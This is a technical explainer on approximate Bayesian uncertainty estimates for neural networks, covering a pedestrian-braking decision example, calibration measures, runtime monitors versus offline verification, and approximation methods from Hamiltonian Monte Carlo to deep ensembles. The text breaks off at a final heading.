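# Approximate Bayesian uncertainty in deployed AI systems: runtime decisions and offline verification

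## What is a Bayesian uncertainty estimate, and what decisions could rest on it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and ordinary training ends with one setting of them. Given a new input, a network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, warn against reading those numbers as probabilities, because softmax only rescales the scores and the results are often overconfident.

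A finite set of examples rarely singles out one setting of a neural network's weights. Many settings fit the examples about equally well but give different predictions for inputs that the examples did not cover. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of these settings, each counted in proportion to its plausibility, and the spread of their predictions for an input serves as a measure of how much the training data left open. David MacKay and Radford Neal worked out this approach for neural networks in the first half of the 1990s. People now want it mostly as a warning, because a report of high uncertainty gives a human the chance to step in before anyone acts on the answer. Without one, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) observes, a model with 95% confidence in the wrong class may go unquestioned.

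### From one set of weights to many

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data. The prior, $p(w)$, states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the common choice of a bell curve centred on zero, with its own width for each layer of the network. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability of the observed labels if $w$ were the right setting; for a classifier it is the product of the softmax probabilities that $w$ gives to the correct labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the data are in:

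$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

A setting that fits the data badly becomes less plausible, and two settings that fit equally well keep the ratio they had under the prior. The denominator of Bayes' rule is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and Cobb and colleagues call it the bottleneck of the whole procedure. There is no algebraic shortcut, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) gives this nonlinearity as the reason exact inference is intractable.

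To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

In practice, people compute the sum on the right. They replace the true posterior with a simpler one, using a method such as variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout or the Laplace approximation. They then draw $M$ settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from it and average the resulting predictions. Each of these posterior samples normally requires one forward pass, a complete run of the network from input to output. A Bayesian uncertainty estimate is a number computed from the $M$ predictions, usually from their average or spread.

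### Noise and ignorance

The spread matters because a prediction can be uncertain for different reasons. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherently random effects, such as the toss of a fair coin, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is best, and more data could reduce it.

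The usual way to separate them uses entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. With two classes it runs from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit at fifty-fifty. The total uncertainty of the predictive distribution splits exactly into two terms:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

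The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the label. Suppose there are two posterior samples and two classes. If both samples give each class a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one sample gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each prediction has only 0.08 bits of entropy, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. When the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, variance replaces entropy. The aleatoric part is then the mean of the predicted variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted means.

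The formula is exact, but its terms measure less than their labels imply. If the two samples give 0.6 and 0.4, they disagree about which class is likelier, yet the mutual information is only 0.03 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg report this weakness from earlier work and call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model and features. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) treat the mutual information as an estimator of how far the entropy would fall with unlimited new data, and say it could be very inaccurate. The problem may be worse in larger networks. According to research collected in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the two terms often rise and fall together, and the epistemic term can shrink as models grow,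 even where gaps in the training data remain.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a simple example to challenge the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce. Inputs come from two regions, and a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. In region A, labels are coin flips independent of the hidden bit, while in region B the label equals the bit. If all the training examples come from region A, the mutual information between a region B label and the hidden bit stays at one full bit, however many examples there are. A single example from region B reduces it to zero. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore reducible only by data from the right place. In a noisier version, a small share of the training data comes from region B, and the number of examples needed to reduce the uncertainty grows as one over that share. If the share is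 one in a million, the uncertainty barely changes until the training set holds about a million examples. Similarly, if a fleet of cars records another year of data on the same roads, that data provides very little information about roads the fleet never drives.

### A car, a pedestrian and ten samples

An estimate of uncertainty is worth its cost only if some action depends on it. Bayesian decision theory supplies the rule. Attach a loss $\ell(a, y)$ to every combination of action $a$ and outcome $y$, and take the action with the least expected loss under the predictive distribution:

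$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x, D)\,\ell(a, y).$$

Suppose a car can either brake or drive on. Driving on when a pedestrian is present has a loss of 1,000, braking when no one is there has a loss of 1, and the right choice has a loss of 0. If $p$ is the probability that a pedestrian is present, the expected loss is $1{,}000p$ for driving on and $1 - p$ for braking, so the car should brake once $p$ exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

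For one camera image, nine of ten posterior samples might give a probability of 0.0001 and the tenth 0.05. The average is 0.0051, about five times the threshold. Driving on therefore has an expected loss of about 5.1, against about 1 for braking, so the car should brake. If a single network gave 0.0001, the expected loss of driving on would be 0.1, and the car would keep driving.

The rule depends only on the value 0.0051, so a single network that produced the same value would lead to the same braking decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write more generally that, for an agent that has to decide, the source of its uncertainty "might actually be irrelevant". The distinction between noise and ignorance matters when the options include slowing down to look again, because another look helps only with uncertainty that more information can remove.

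Entropy would be a poor guide for this car. The averaged prediction has an entropy of about 0.05 bits, less than the 0.08 bits of a plain 99% "no pedestrian", so by this measure the image that calls for braking counts as one of the clear ones. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This gives the variance when the loss is squared error and the entropy when the loss is logarithmic. For the car, it gives the smaller of $1{,}000p$ and $1 - p$, which is 0.995 at $p = 0.0051$, almost the highest possible value, and 0.1 at $p = 0.0001$.

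Ten samples can also be too few to reveal disagreement. If models that disagree with the majority prediction make up a tenth of the posterior's weight, ten random draws will miss them about 35% of the time. Bringing that below 1% takes 44 draws, each with its own forward pass.

The rule is only as good as the distribution it uses. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that "Bayes-optimal" implies nothing about how well beliefs match reality, so an action can be optimal for a given set of beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The rule's guarantee also assumes the true predictive distribution, which nobody has for a neural network. *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that the guarantee doesn't hold with an approximate one. Cobb and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work, in which a temperature sensor is used to predict catastrophic engine failure.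 The sensor's accuracy matters most near the critical temperature, and an approximation chosen for its overall closeness may be poor there. For the car, accuracy matters most near 0.001. Cobb and colleagues therefore build the costs into the approximation. On street scenes, with high value placed on pedestrians and cars, this improved accuracy on both without reducing accuracy on the background.

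The assumed costs may also be wrong. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking may itself be unsafe for a car on a highway. If needless braking there has a cost of 50 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 0.048, and the same ten samples support driving on.

### Checking the probabilities

A threshold of 0.001 makes sense only if things with a stated probability of 0.001 happen about once in a thousand times. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is calibration. Its most common measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

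$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the result depends on the choice of bins. It also barely detects errors in the probabilities of rare dangers. With ten bins of equal width, pedestrian probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0051 fall in the same bin, and swapping one for the other on every image changes the error by at most 0.005, so a car could score very well and still brake at the wrong times.

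Negative log likelihood is a stricter measure than calibration error. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so lower is better. If a pedestrian was there, a model that gave that a probability of 0.0001 scores 9.2 (in natural logarithms) and one that gave 0.0051 scores 5.3. Negative log likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Always stating the base rate can give a perfect calibration error, but it scores worse on average than a better-informed forecast.

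Temperature scaling can correct a classifier's confidence without a posterior. It divides the raw scores by one number, $T$, before the softmax, and engineers fit $T$ on data held back from training. A value above 1 makes the outputs less confident. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change, and the only extra work at runtime is one division. A Bayesian method that needs ten forward passes is worth using only if it does better. In the pedestrian example, a temperature above 4/3 raises the single network's 0.0001 above the braking threshold. But it also raises every other 0.0001, including those on empty roads where all ten samples agree, so the car would keep braking unnecessarily. A single temperature can correct the general level of confidence but cannot identify the image on which the samples disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg also conclude that corrections of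 this kind help on inputs like the training data but can leave a model confidently wrong under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. They add that modern networks are often better calibrated before any correction than the ones that prompted this literature, which weakens the case for correcting confidence on familiar inputs, whether by Bayesian methods or others.

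In selective prediction, a system answers when its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold $\tau$ and abstains otherwise. Feng and colleagues use the entropy of the predictive distribution as the score. Raising $\tau$ produces more answers and usually more errors among them, and a risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of inputs answered. Selective prediction assumes that someone or something can take over when the system abstains. In a car this is often the human driver, and Ferreira and colleagues consider that handover hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction.

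### In operation or beforehand

Engineers can compute any of these numbers while a system runs, to choose its next action, or before release, to judge whether it should run at all. Only the runtime decision has an operational deadline. Ferreira and colleagues write about safety monitors, which check another component during operation and trigger corrective action. In their account, a monitor must keep the system out of dangerous states and available for its work, within the limits of the execution time and hardware at hand. Ten forward passes may exceed those limits on the road, but a test laboratory can run a thousand per image if it has the electricity and time.

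Runtime checks have an advantage in coverage because they always examine the input the system is currently handling, though only one at a time. Offline work covers only the inputs that engineers collected, simulated or described mathematically.

The consequences of a mistake also differ. A runtime mistake can immediately affect how the system moves, though some mistakes matter more than others. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may change nothing. An offline mistake produces false assurance. It causes no immediate harm, and a colleague may catch it before release, but otherwise every copy of the system ships with the same flaw.

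Offline verification is not a settled practice either. Safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill people or do severe damage, normally need certification, a third party's written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and wrote that no certification method in this sense yet existed for machine-learning software. The older standards assume that people write down the rules a program follows, whereas a neural network learns its rules from training data.

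### The dispute

Ferreira and colleagues make the bluntest case for confining approximate Bayesian methods to offline work. They grant that, in theory, a good safety monitor needs only a clear understanding of a model's uncertainty. But they argue that the methods with provably accurate estimates are intractable for real-time tasks in autonomous systems, and that the approximations, depending on how much they simplify, either still require too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical use. They add that "the landscape could change soon".

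That verdict covers perception in cars, drones and robots, which run on small onboard computers. A hospital system with several minutes per scan has much more time to compute. The verdict is also a judgement based on reading the literature, without timings, and according to the same survey, the research so far does not permit definitive conclusions about how well the various detection techniques work. Some methods are also faster, needing only one forward pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these, all from 2020 to 2023, close to the best available at spotting unfamiliar inputs, although their ratings are coarse grades from studies with different data and networks.

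The 2024 survey also contains the opposing view, which starts from the problem of coverage. Ferreira and colleagues hold that nobody can validate a perception system over its complete operating domain because images vary in too many ways, so conventional offline measures are often insufficient. They cite an experiment in which offline tests gave more optimistic results than simulation, which exposed several safety violations that the offline tests could not find. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have also argued for run-time checks on AI agents.

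Both arguments can be right. A car will eventually meet an overturned truck unlike any in its test set, so there is good reason to run some check while it drives. Whether that check should be Bayesian depends on whether the estimate can arrive in time and whether it is reliable on an image so unlike the training data.

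## How is the posterior approximated, and what does each method lose?

Whether an uncertainty estimate is reliable and ready in time depends on how engineers approximate the true posterior. A computer can easily multiply the likelihood by the prior for one setting of the weights, but Bayes' rule requires integrating that product over all possible settings.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Approximating the integral with only two values per weight still means summing $2^n$ terms for $n$ weights. For 10 million weights, the number of terms has about three million digits. Sampling weights from the prior doesn't help, because almost all samples fit the data badly and contribute almost nothing to the sum.

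The shape of the posterior is another obstacle. If two hidden units (the intermediate values inside a network) swap places along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion orderings, so a small network with three such layers has about $10^{40}$ equivalent copies of any solution. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) describes further symmetries. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling the weights entering it and halving those leaving it gives the same function.

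An approximation loses nothing by missing an equivalent copy, because the copy makes the same predictions. The posterior also has regions whose predictions differ, and an approximation that misses those will underestimate the disagreement between predictions. Kobialka and colleagues found that the posterior landscape becomes smoother and better connected as networks grow, which makes sampling from it easier than one would expect from the number of copies.

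### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid the impossible sum by moving from one setting of the weights to another and only ever comparing the two. The unknown $p(D)$ cancels in the comparison. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chooses its moves by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape whose height is

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

so that plausible settings lie in the valleys. Each round starts with a random push, the momentum $r$. The computer then simulates the motion in many small "leapfrog" steps of size $\Delta$:

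$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \Delta\, r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

A perfect simulation would conserve the total energy $U(w) + \tfrac12 r^\top r$. Simulating in small steps conserves it only roughly, so the computer accepts the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{-\delta})$, where $\delta$ is the rise in energy, and otherwise returns to the starting point. After enough repetitions, the visited settings are samples from the true posterior.

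Every leapfrog step needs the slope of $U$, and therefore a pass over the whole training set. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) is the largest demonstration. It trained a 20-layer image classifier on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each trajectory had a length of $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation, about 0.70, and a step size of 0.00001, which gives 70,248 steps per sample. Three chains of 290 samples each, with the first 50 of each discarded, left 720 samples. This took over 60 million passes through the training data, on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Using longer steps to reduce the number of passes was not practical, because in a short test, steps fifty times as long cut the average acceptance rate from 72% to 12.5%.

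HMC reached about 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for one conventionally trained network. Izmailov and colleagues present HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, and call it impractical for most real uses. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters. HMC is also an imperfect reference, because no test can prove that a chain has found all the important regions of the posterior. The three chains gave consistent predictions on most test images, but they clearly sampled from different regions for some individual weights.

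Some samplers need less computation because they estimate the slope of the log posterior from a small batch of data and skip the acceptance test. This introduces a bias but makes the computation manageable. One such run by Izmailov and colleagues took 10,000 passes through the data and produced 900 samples. With any sampler, each stored sample is a full copy of the network.

### Mean-field variational inference

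Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. Engineers choose a family of simple distributions $q_\phi(w)$ and adjust the settings $\phi$ until $q_\phi$ is as close as possible to the posterior. The mean-field version gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of all the others:

$$q_\phi(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}(w_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2).$$

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log q_\phi(w) - \log p(w \mid D)$ over draws from $q_\phi$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains $p(D)$, but a rearrangement solves the problem:

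$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $\phi$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the last term by the same amount. The ELBO contains only quantities that a computer can estimate. Its first part measures how well the sampled networks fit the data, and its second part penalises distance from the prior.

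Training requires the slope of the ELBO with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but these affect the ELBO through randomly drawn weights. The reparameterisation trick writes each weight as $w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn from a fixed standard bell curve that doesn't depend on $\mu_i$ or $\sigma_i$. If $\mu_i = 0.5$, $\sigma_i = 0.1$ and the draw is 1.2, the weight is 0.62. The weight's slope is 1 with respect to $\mu_i$ and 1.2 with respect to $\sigma_i$, so ordinary training can proceed.

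With one draw per step, training needs about as many passes as usual, although noise from the draws can slow it down. Storage doubles because each weight needs a mean and a width. For prediction, Izmailov and colleagues averaged 50 samples, and Kobialka and colleagues averaged 100.

The independence assumption discards every correlation between weights. If a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, a larger value of one requires a smaller value of the other, and independent bell curves cannot represent that. When two weights in a bell-shaped posterior have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.99, the best mean-field fit gives each only 14% of its true standard deviation (a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$). The fit is too narrow because this form of the KL divergence heavily penalises covering settings that the posterior excludes but hardly penalises leaving out plausible ones. For the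 same reason, the fit tends to settle on a single peak.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a guard against overfitting. On each training step the computer sets each hidden unit to zero with probability $p$, and engineers normally switch this off once training ends. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and treating repeated runs as posterior samples. For each layer, a forward pass uses the weight matrix

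$$\widehat{W} = W\,\mathrm{diag}(\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p),$$

in which each $\varepsilon_i$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. Training is ordinary dropout training and storage is one copy of the network, which explains much of the method's popularity. Recent experiments have used 20 passes per prediction (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026)), 25 (*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025)) and 50 (*A Tale of Two Variances* (2026)).

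The weakness is that much of the spread comes from the dropout rate $p$, which engineers usually pick by hand. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 units contributing 0.1 each, and the software rescales the surviving units to keep the average at 10. The standard deviation is then 0.33 if $p$ is 0.1 and 1.0 if $p$ is 0.5, with the same weights and data. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* lists the two rates as separate methods, which seems right.

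*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that, in linear models, dropout uncertainty doesn't fall as the dataset grows unless someone changes the dropout rate or the regularisation. It also notes that the training objective is not strictly an ELBO. Dropout therefore has a weaker Bayesian justification than its wide use might suggest.

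### Two clusters and the gap between them

A network that has seen data in two separate regions and nothing in between ought to be less certain in the gap. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units cannot properly represent this added uncertainty under either mean-field inference or dropout.

For mean-field inference, take two inputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ on a line through the origin, with the origin between them, and a third input $\mathbf{r}$ on that line, closer to the origin than both. Then

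$$\mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{r})] \le \mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{p})] + \mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{q})],$$

where $\mathbb{V}[f]$ is the variance of the network's output. A similar bound holds for lines that cross one of the coordinate planes at a right angle. For dropout that leaves the inputs alone, the variance is a convex function of the input, so anywhere on a line segment it is at most the larger of the values at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be no more than 0.14 in the gap under mean-field inference and 0.1 under dropout, however wide the gap is.

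The proof for dropout is short. With the first layer fixed, the output is a weighted sum of hidden units $\psi(a_i(x))$, and because the output weights $w_i$ are independent, their variances simply add:

$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b],$$

where $b$ is a constant offset. Each term is either flat or curves upwards, so the sum can't have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms, and those could produce one. Better training or a different prior can't help, since the limit is in the family of distributions itself.

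The true posterior has no such limit. Foong and colleagues compared the approximations with HMC and a Gaussian process on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data. A Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process when its hidden layer is infinitely wide, and exact inference is then possible. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable results, with clearly higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data.

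The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and real networks have many. Foong and colleagues also proved that two hidden layers are enough, in principle, to produce any continuous pattern of means and variances. In their construction for mean-field inference, one unit in the second hidden layer outputs the desired mean. Another outputs $\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the desired variance. That unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so it adds $h(x)$ to the variance and nothing to the mean.

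Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) built a broader defence of mean-field inference on this idea in *Liberty or Depth*. A deep network multiplies the weights of successive layers, and products of independent weights can be correlated. For example, if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent, $a$ has variance 1, and $b$ and $c$ have mean 1, then $ab$ and $ac$ have a covariance of 1 because they share $a$. A deep network with independent weights can therefore act like a shallow one with correlated weights. They proved this in detail for networks without nonlinear units and extended it in part to nonlinear ones. They also showed that a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers can match any smooth predictive distribution.

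They also ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights and measured how much a Gaussian fitted to one peak of the posterior loses by ignoring correlations between weights. The loss was large for shallow networks and almost disappeared in deep ones. The results for the deepest networks are the least reliable, because HMC may not have found good solutions there. With ReLU units, the accuracy of its samples fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten.

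Training may not find a good approximation even when a theorem proves that one exists. In experiments by Foong and colleagues, mean-field inference and dropout often gave standard deviations about ten times too small along a line between the two clusters, and adding layers didn't fix this. When they started training from a solution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, optimising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective causes at least part of the problem.

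They then tested whether the flaw matters for a decision, using 11,934 measurements of a naval propulsion system. In each of 50 rounds, they revealed the answer for the measurement the model was least certain about and retrained the model. With the Gaussian process, the final error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 when measurements were chosen at random. With mean-field inference and one hidden layer, this method raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, which is about the error from always predicting the average. With four hidden layers, the error was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for random choice, so the uncertainty estimates no longer did harm but were still of almost no use for choosing data.

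Farquhar and colleagues accept that mean-field inference does poorly on small regression problems, but object to generalising from them. The bound applies only to certain lines and loosens quickly away from them. With ten input dimensions, it allows the variance in the gap to be up to 1,024 times the average at the surrounding corners. It also concerns raw outputs, not the class a classifier picks. They adjusted the balance between prior and data to get a deeper network with raised uncertainty in a gap, and the result still fell short of HMC.

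Izmailov and colleagues tested a network closer to the large classifiers that this defence concerns. On their 20-layer network, mean-field inference picked the same class as HMC on 88.8% of test images, less often than any other approximation they tried. Separate HMC chains agreed with each other on 94.0%, so depth had not brought the mean-field predictions close to HMC's. The comparison can't show that missing correlations caused the gap, because a mean-field fit also covers only one peak of the posterior. Farquhar and colleagues compared mean-field inference mainly with other single-peak approximations, so both results can hold.

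### The Laplace approximation

Mean-field inference and dropout both need preparation before training. The Laplace approximation works on a network that someone has already trained. It takes the trained weights $w^*$ as the peak of the posterior and measures how sharply the posterior falls away around them. Near a peak, the logarithm of any smooth distribution is roughly a downward parabola, and the exponential of a downward parabola is a bell curve. The result is

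$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(w^*,\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H \approx J^\top \Upsilon J + \tau^{-2} I.$$

Here $H$ is the curvature, $J$ describes how each training output changes with each weight, $\Upsilon$ weights the outputs by their precision, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the prior. Where the curvature is high, the data constrain a weight tightly. Kobialka and colleagues show that in any direction where moving the weights leaves the training outputs unchanged, $J$ contributes nothing and the approximation is the same as the prior.

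The problem is the size of $H$. A full covariance matrix for 10 million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, which take up about 400 terabytes at 4 bytes each. Symmetry would halve that, but inverting the matrix would still take about $10^{21}$ operations. Every practical version therefore discards most of it. The table assumes ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, followed by a small output layer of 1,000 by 10.

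| Part of the covariance kept | Numbers stored | Memory at 4 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of weights | $10^{14}$ | 400 TB |
| Pairs within the same layer | $10^{13}$ | 40 TB |
| Kronecker factors for each layer | about $2 \times 10^{7}$ | about 80 MB |
| Diagonal only | $10^{7}$ | 40 MB |
| Output layer only, all pairs | $10^{8}$ | 400 MB |
| Output layer only, Kronecker factors | about $10^{6}$ | 4 MB |

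The Kronecker-factored version describes each layer with two small matrices, one for correlations among the layer's inputs and one for those among its outputs, and multiplies an entry from each to get the covariance of any two weights. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this replaces $10^{12}$ numbers with 2 million. It assumes that the input and output correlations combine independently and that different layers are independent of each other. The diagonal version, like mean-field inference, ignores correlations between weights. David MacKay rejected it in 1992 because those correlations are strong.

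The last-layer version treats everything before the output layer as fixed. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) traces Bayesian inference over only the last layer back to at least 2008. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) trains a network normally, fits a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to its last layer, and tunes the prior's width on the training data.

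The extra training cost is small, roughly another pass or so through the data to collect the curvature. Prediction can be cheap too. If the raw score for one of two classes is $m$ and the approximation gives it a variance of $v$, a standard formula estimates the averaged probability without sampling:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

A score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if $v$ is 0, and 0.81 if $v$ is 16. The square root acts like the temperature in temperature scaling, but it varies by input.

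All versions describe the posterior only around one solution. The last-layer version also cannot distinguish an overturned truck from an empty road if the earlier layers give both the same internal features.

In regression tests by Kobialka and colleagues, on networks of about 700 weights, last-layer Laplace had the worst log predictive density (log likelihood) on all four datasets. Its point predictions were often fine (on one dataset, its typical error was 0.065, against 0.050 for an ensemble), so the poor scores came mostly from the spread it predicted. Differences in how each program modelled the noise may explain part of the gap.

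### SWAG

Stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets its bell curve from the training process. After normal training, the optimiser keeps running at a constant learning rate, so the weights wander around the solution instead of settling. The computer records their running mean $\bar w$, the standard deviation $s$ of each weight, and the last $K$ deviations from the mean as the columns of a matrix $A$. A sample is then

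$$w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(s \odot z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K-1}}\,A z_2\right),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are random draws from standard bell curves and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The $A$ term restores some correlations, though only in $K$ directions out of millions.

The recipe in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* adds 40 rounds of training to an initial 160. With $K = 20$, a network of 10 million weights needs 22 numbers per weight, or 880 megabytes in total. Experiments typically draw 25 or 30 samples and run the network once for each. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages from the training data. Networks that use it need those averages recomputed for every sample, although engineers can do this in advance.

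The learning rate affects how far the weights move during SWAG, so the estimated spread partly reflects the engineers' settings, as it does with dropout. *A Tale of Two Variances* left SWAG out of its main analysis because it often collected too few weight snapshots on small datasets. Gillis and Trappenberg note that standard SWAG covers only one peak of the posterior because the weights stay near one solution. Running it from several starting points removes that limit but multiplies the training compute.

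Published results for SWAG also give some evidence on whether correlations matter in very large networks. Farquhar and colleagues compared its diagonal and low-rank versions on ImageNet, a large image collection, and judged the differences marginal. That is fair for accuracy, where the two versions tied on one network and the diagonal version led by 80.0% to 79.1% on the other. But the difference in calibration is hardly marginal for anyone who uses the predicted probabilities. The low-rank version, which keeps some correlations, cut the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.020 on one network and from 0.057 to 0.028 on the other.

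### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same network several times from different random starting points. They average the predictions as if the trained networks were posterior samples, without fitting a Gaussian.

An ensemble typically has five members, which requires five training runs, five copies in memory and five forward passes. Because each run can end in a different region of the posterior, an ensemble captures some of the disagreement between regions that single-peak methods miss.

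Researchers dispute whether ensembling counts as Bayesian inference. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ensembles as popular "despite lacking a fully Bayesian interpretation". The members are weighted equally, however plausible each one is, and they are optimised end points, not draws from a distribution. There is no known guarantee that adding members brings the average closer to the true posterior. Kobialka and colleagues tried ensembles of 1,000 members. On a bicycle-rental dataset, the ensemble's error was 0.251, against 0.226 for posterior sampling started from the same kind of ensemble. On pictures of clothing, the two methods were almost level, at 87.1% and 87.2% accuracy.

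Izmailov and colleagues defend ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference by comparing their predictions with HMC's. On CIFAR-10, ensembles chose the same class as HMC on 91.5% of images, against 88.8% for mean-field inference, which is widely accepted as a Bayesian method. To match HMC's probabilities, an average of 11.5% of the ensemble's probability would have to move to other classes, compared with 13.6% for mean-field inference and 9.9% for the best of the samplers that need less computation than HMC.

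This result is a good argument for judging methods by their predictions rather than their derivation. However, these ensembles had 50 members, so the result doesn't show that ensembles with the usual five members come as close. The anchored ensemble is a compromise that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior during training. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this makes the ensemble an approximate form of posterior inference.

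### Which approximation do researchers now prefer?

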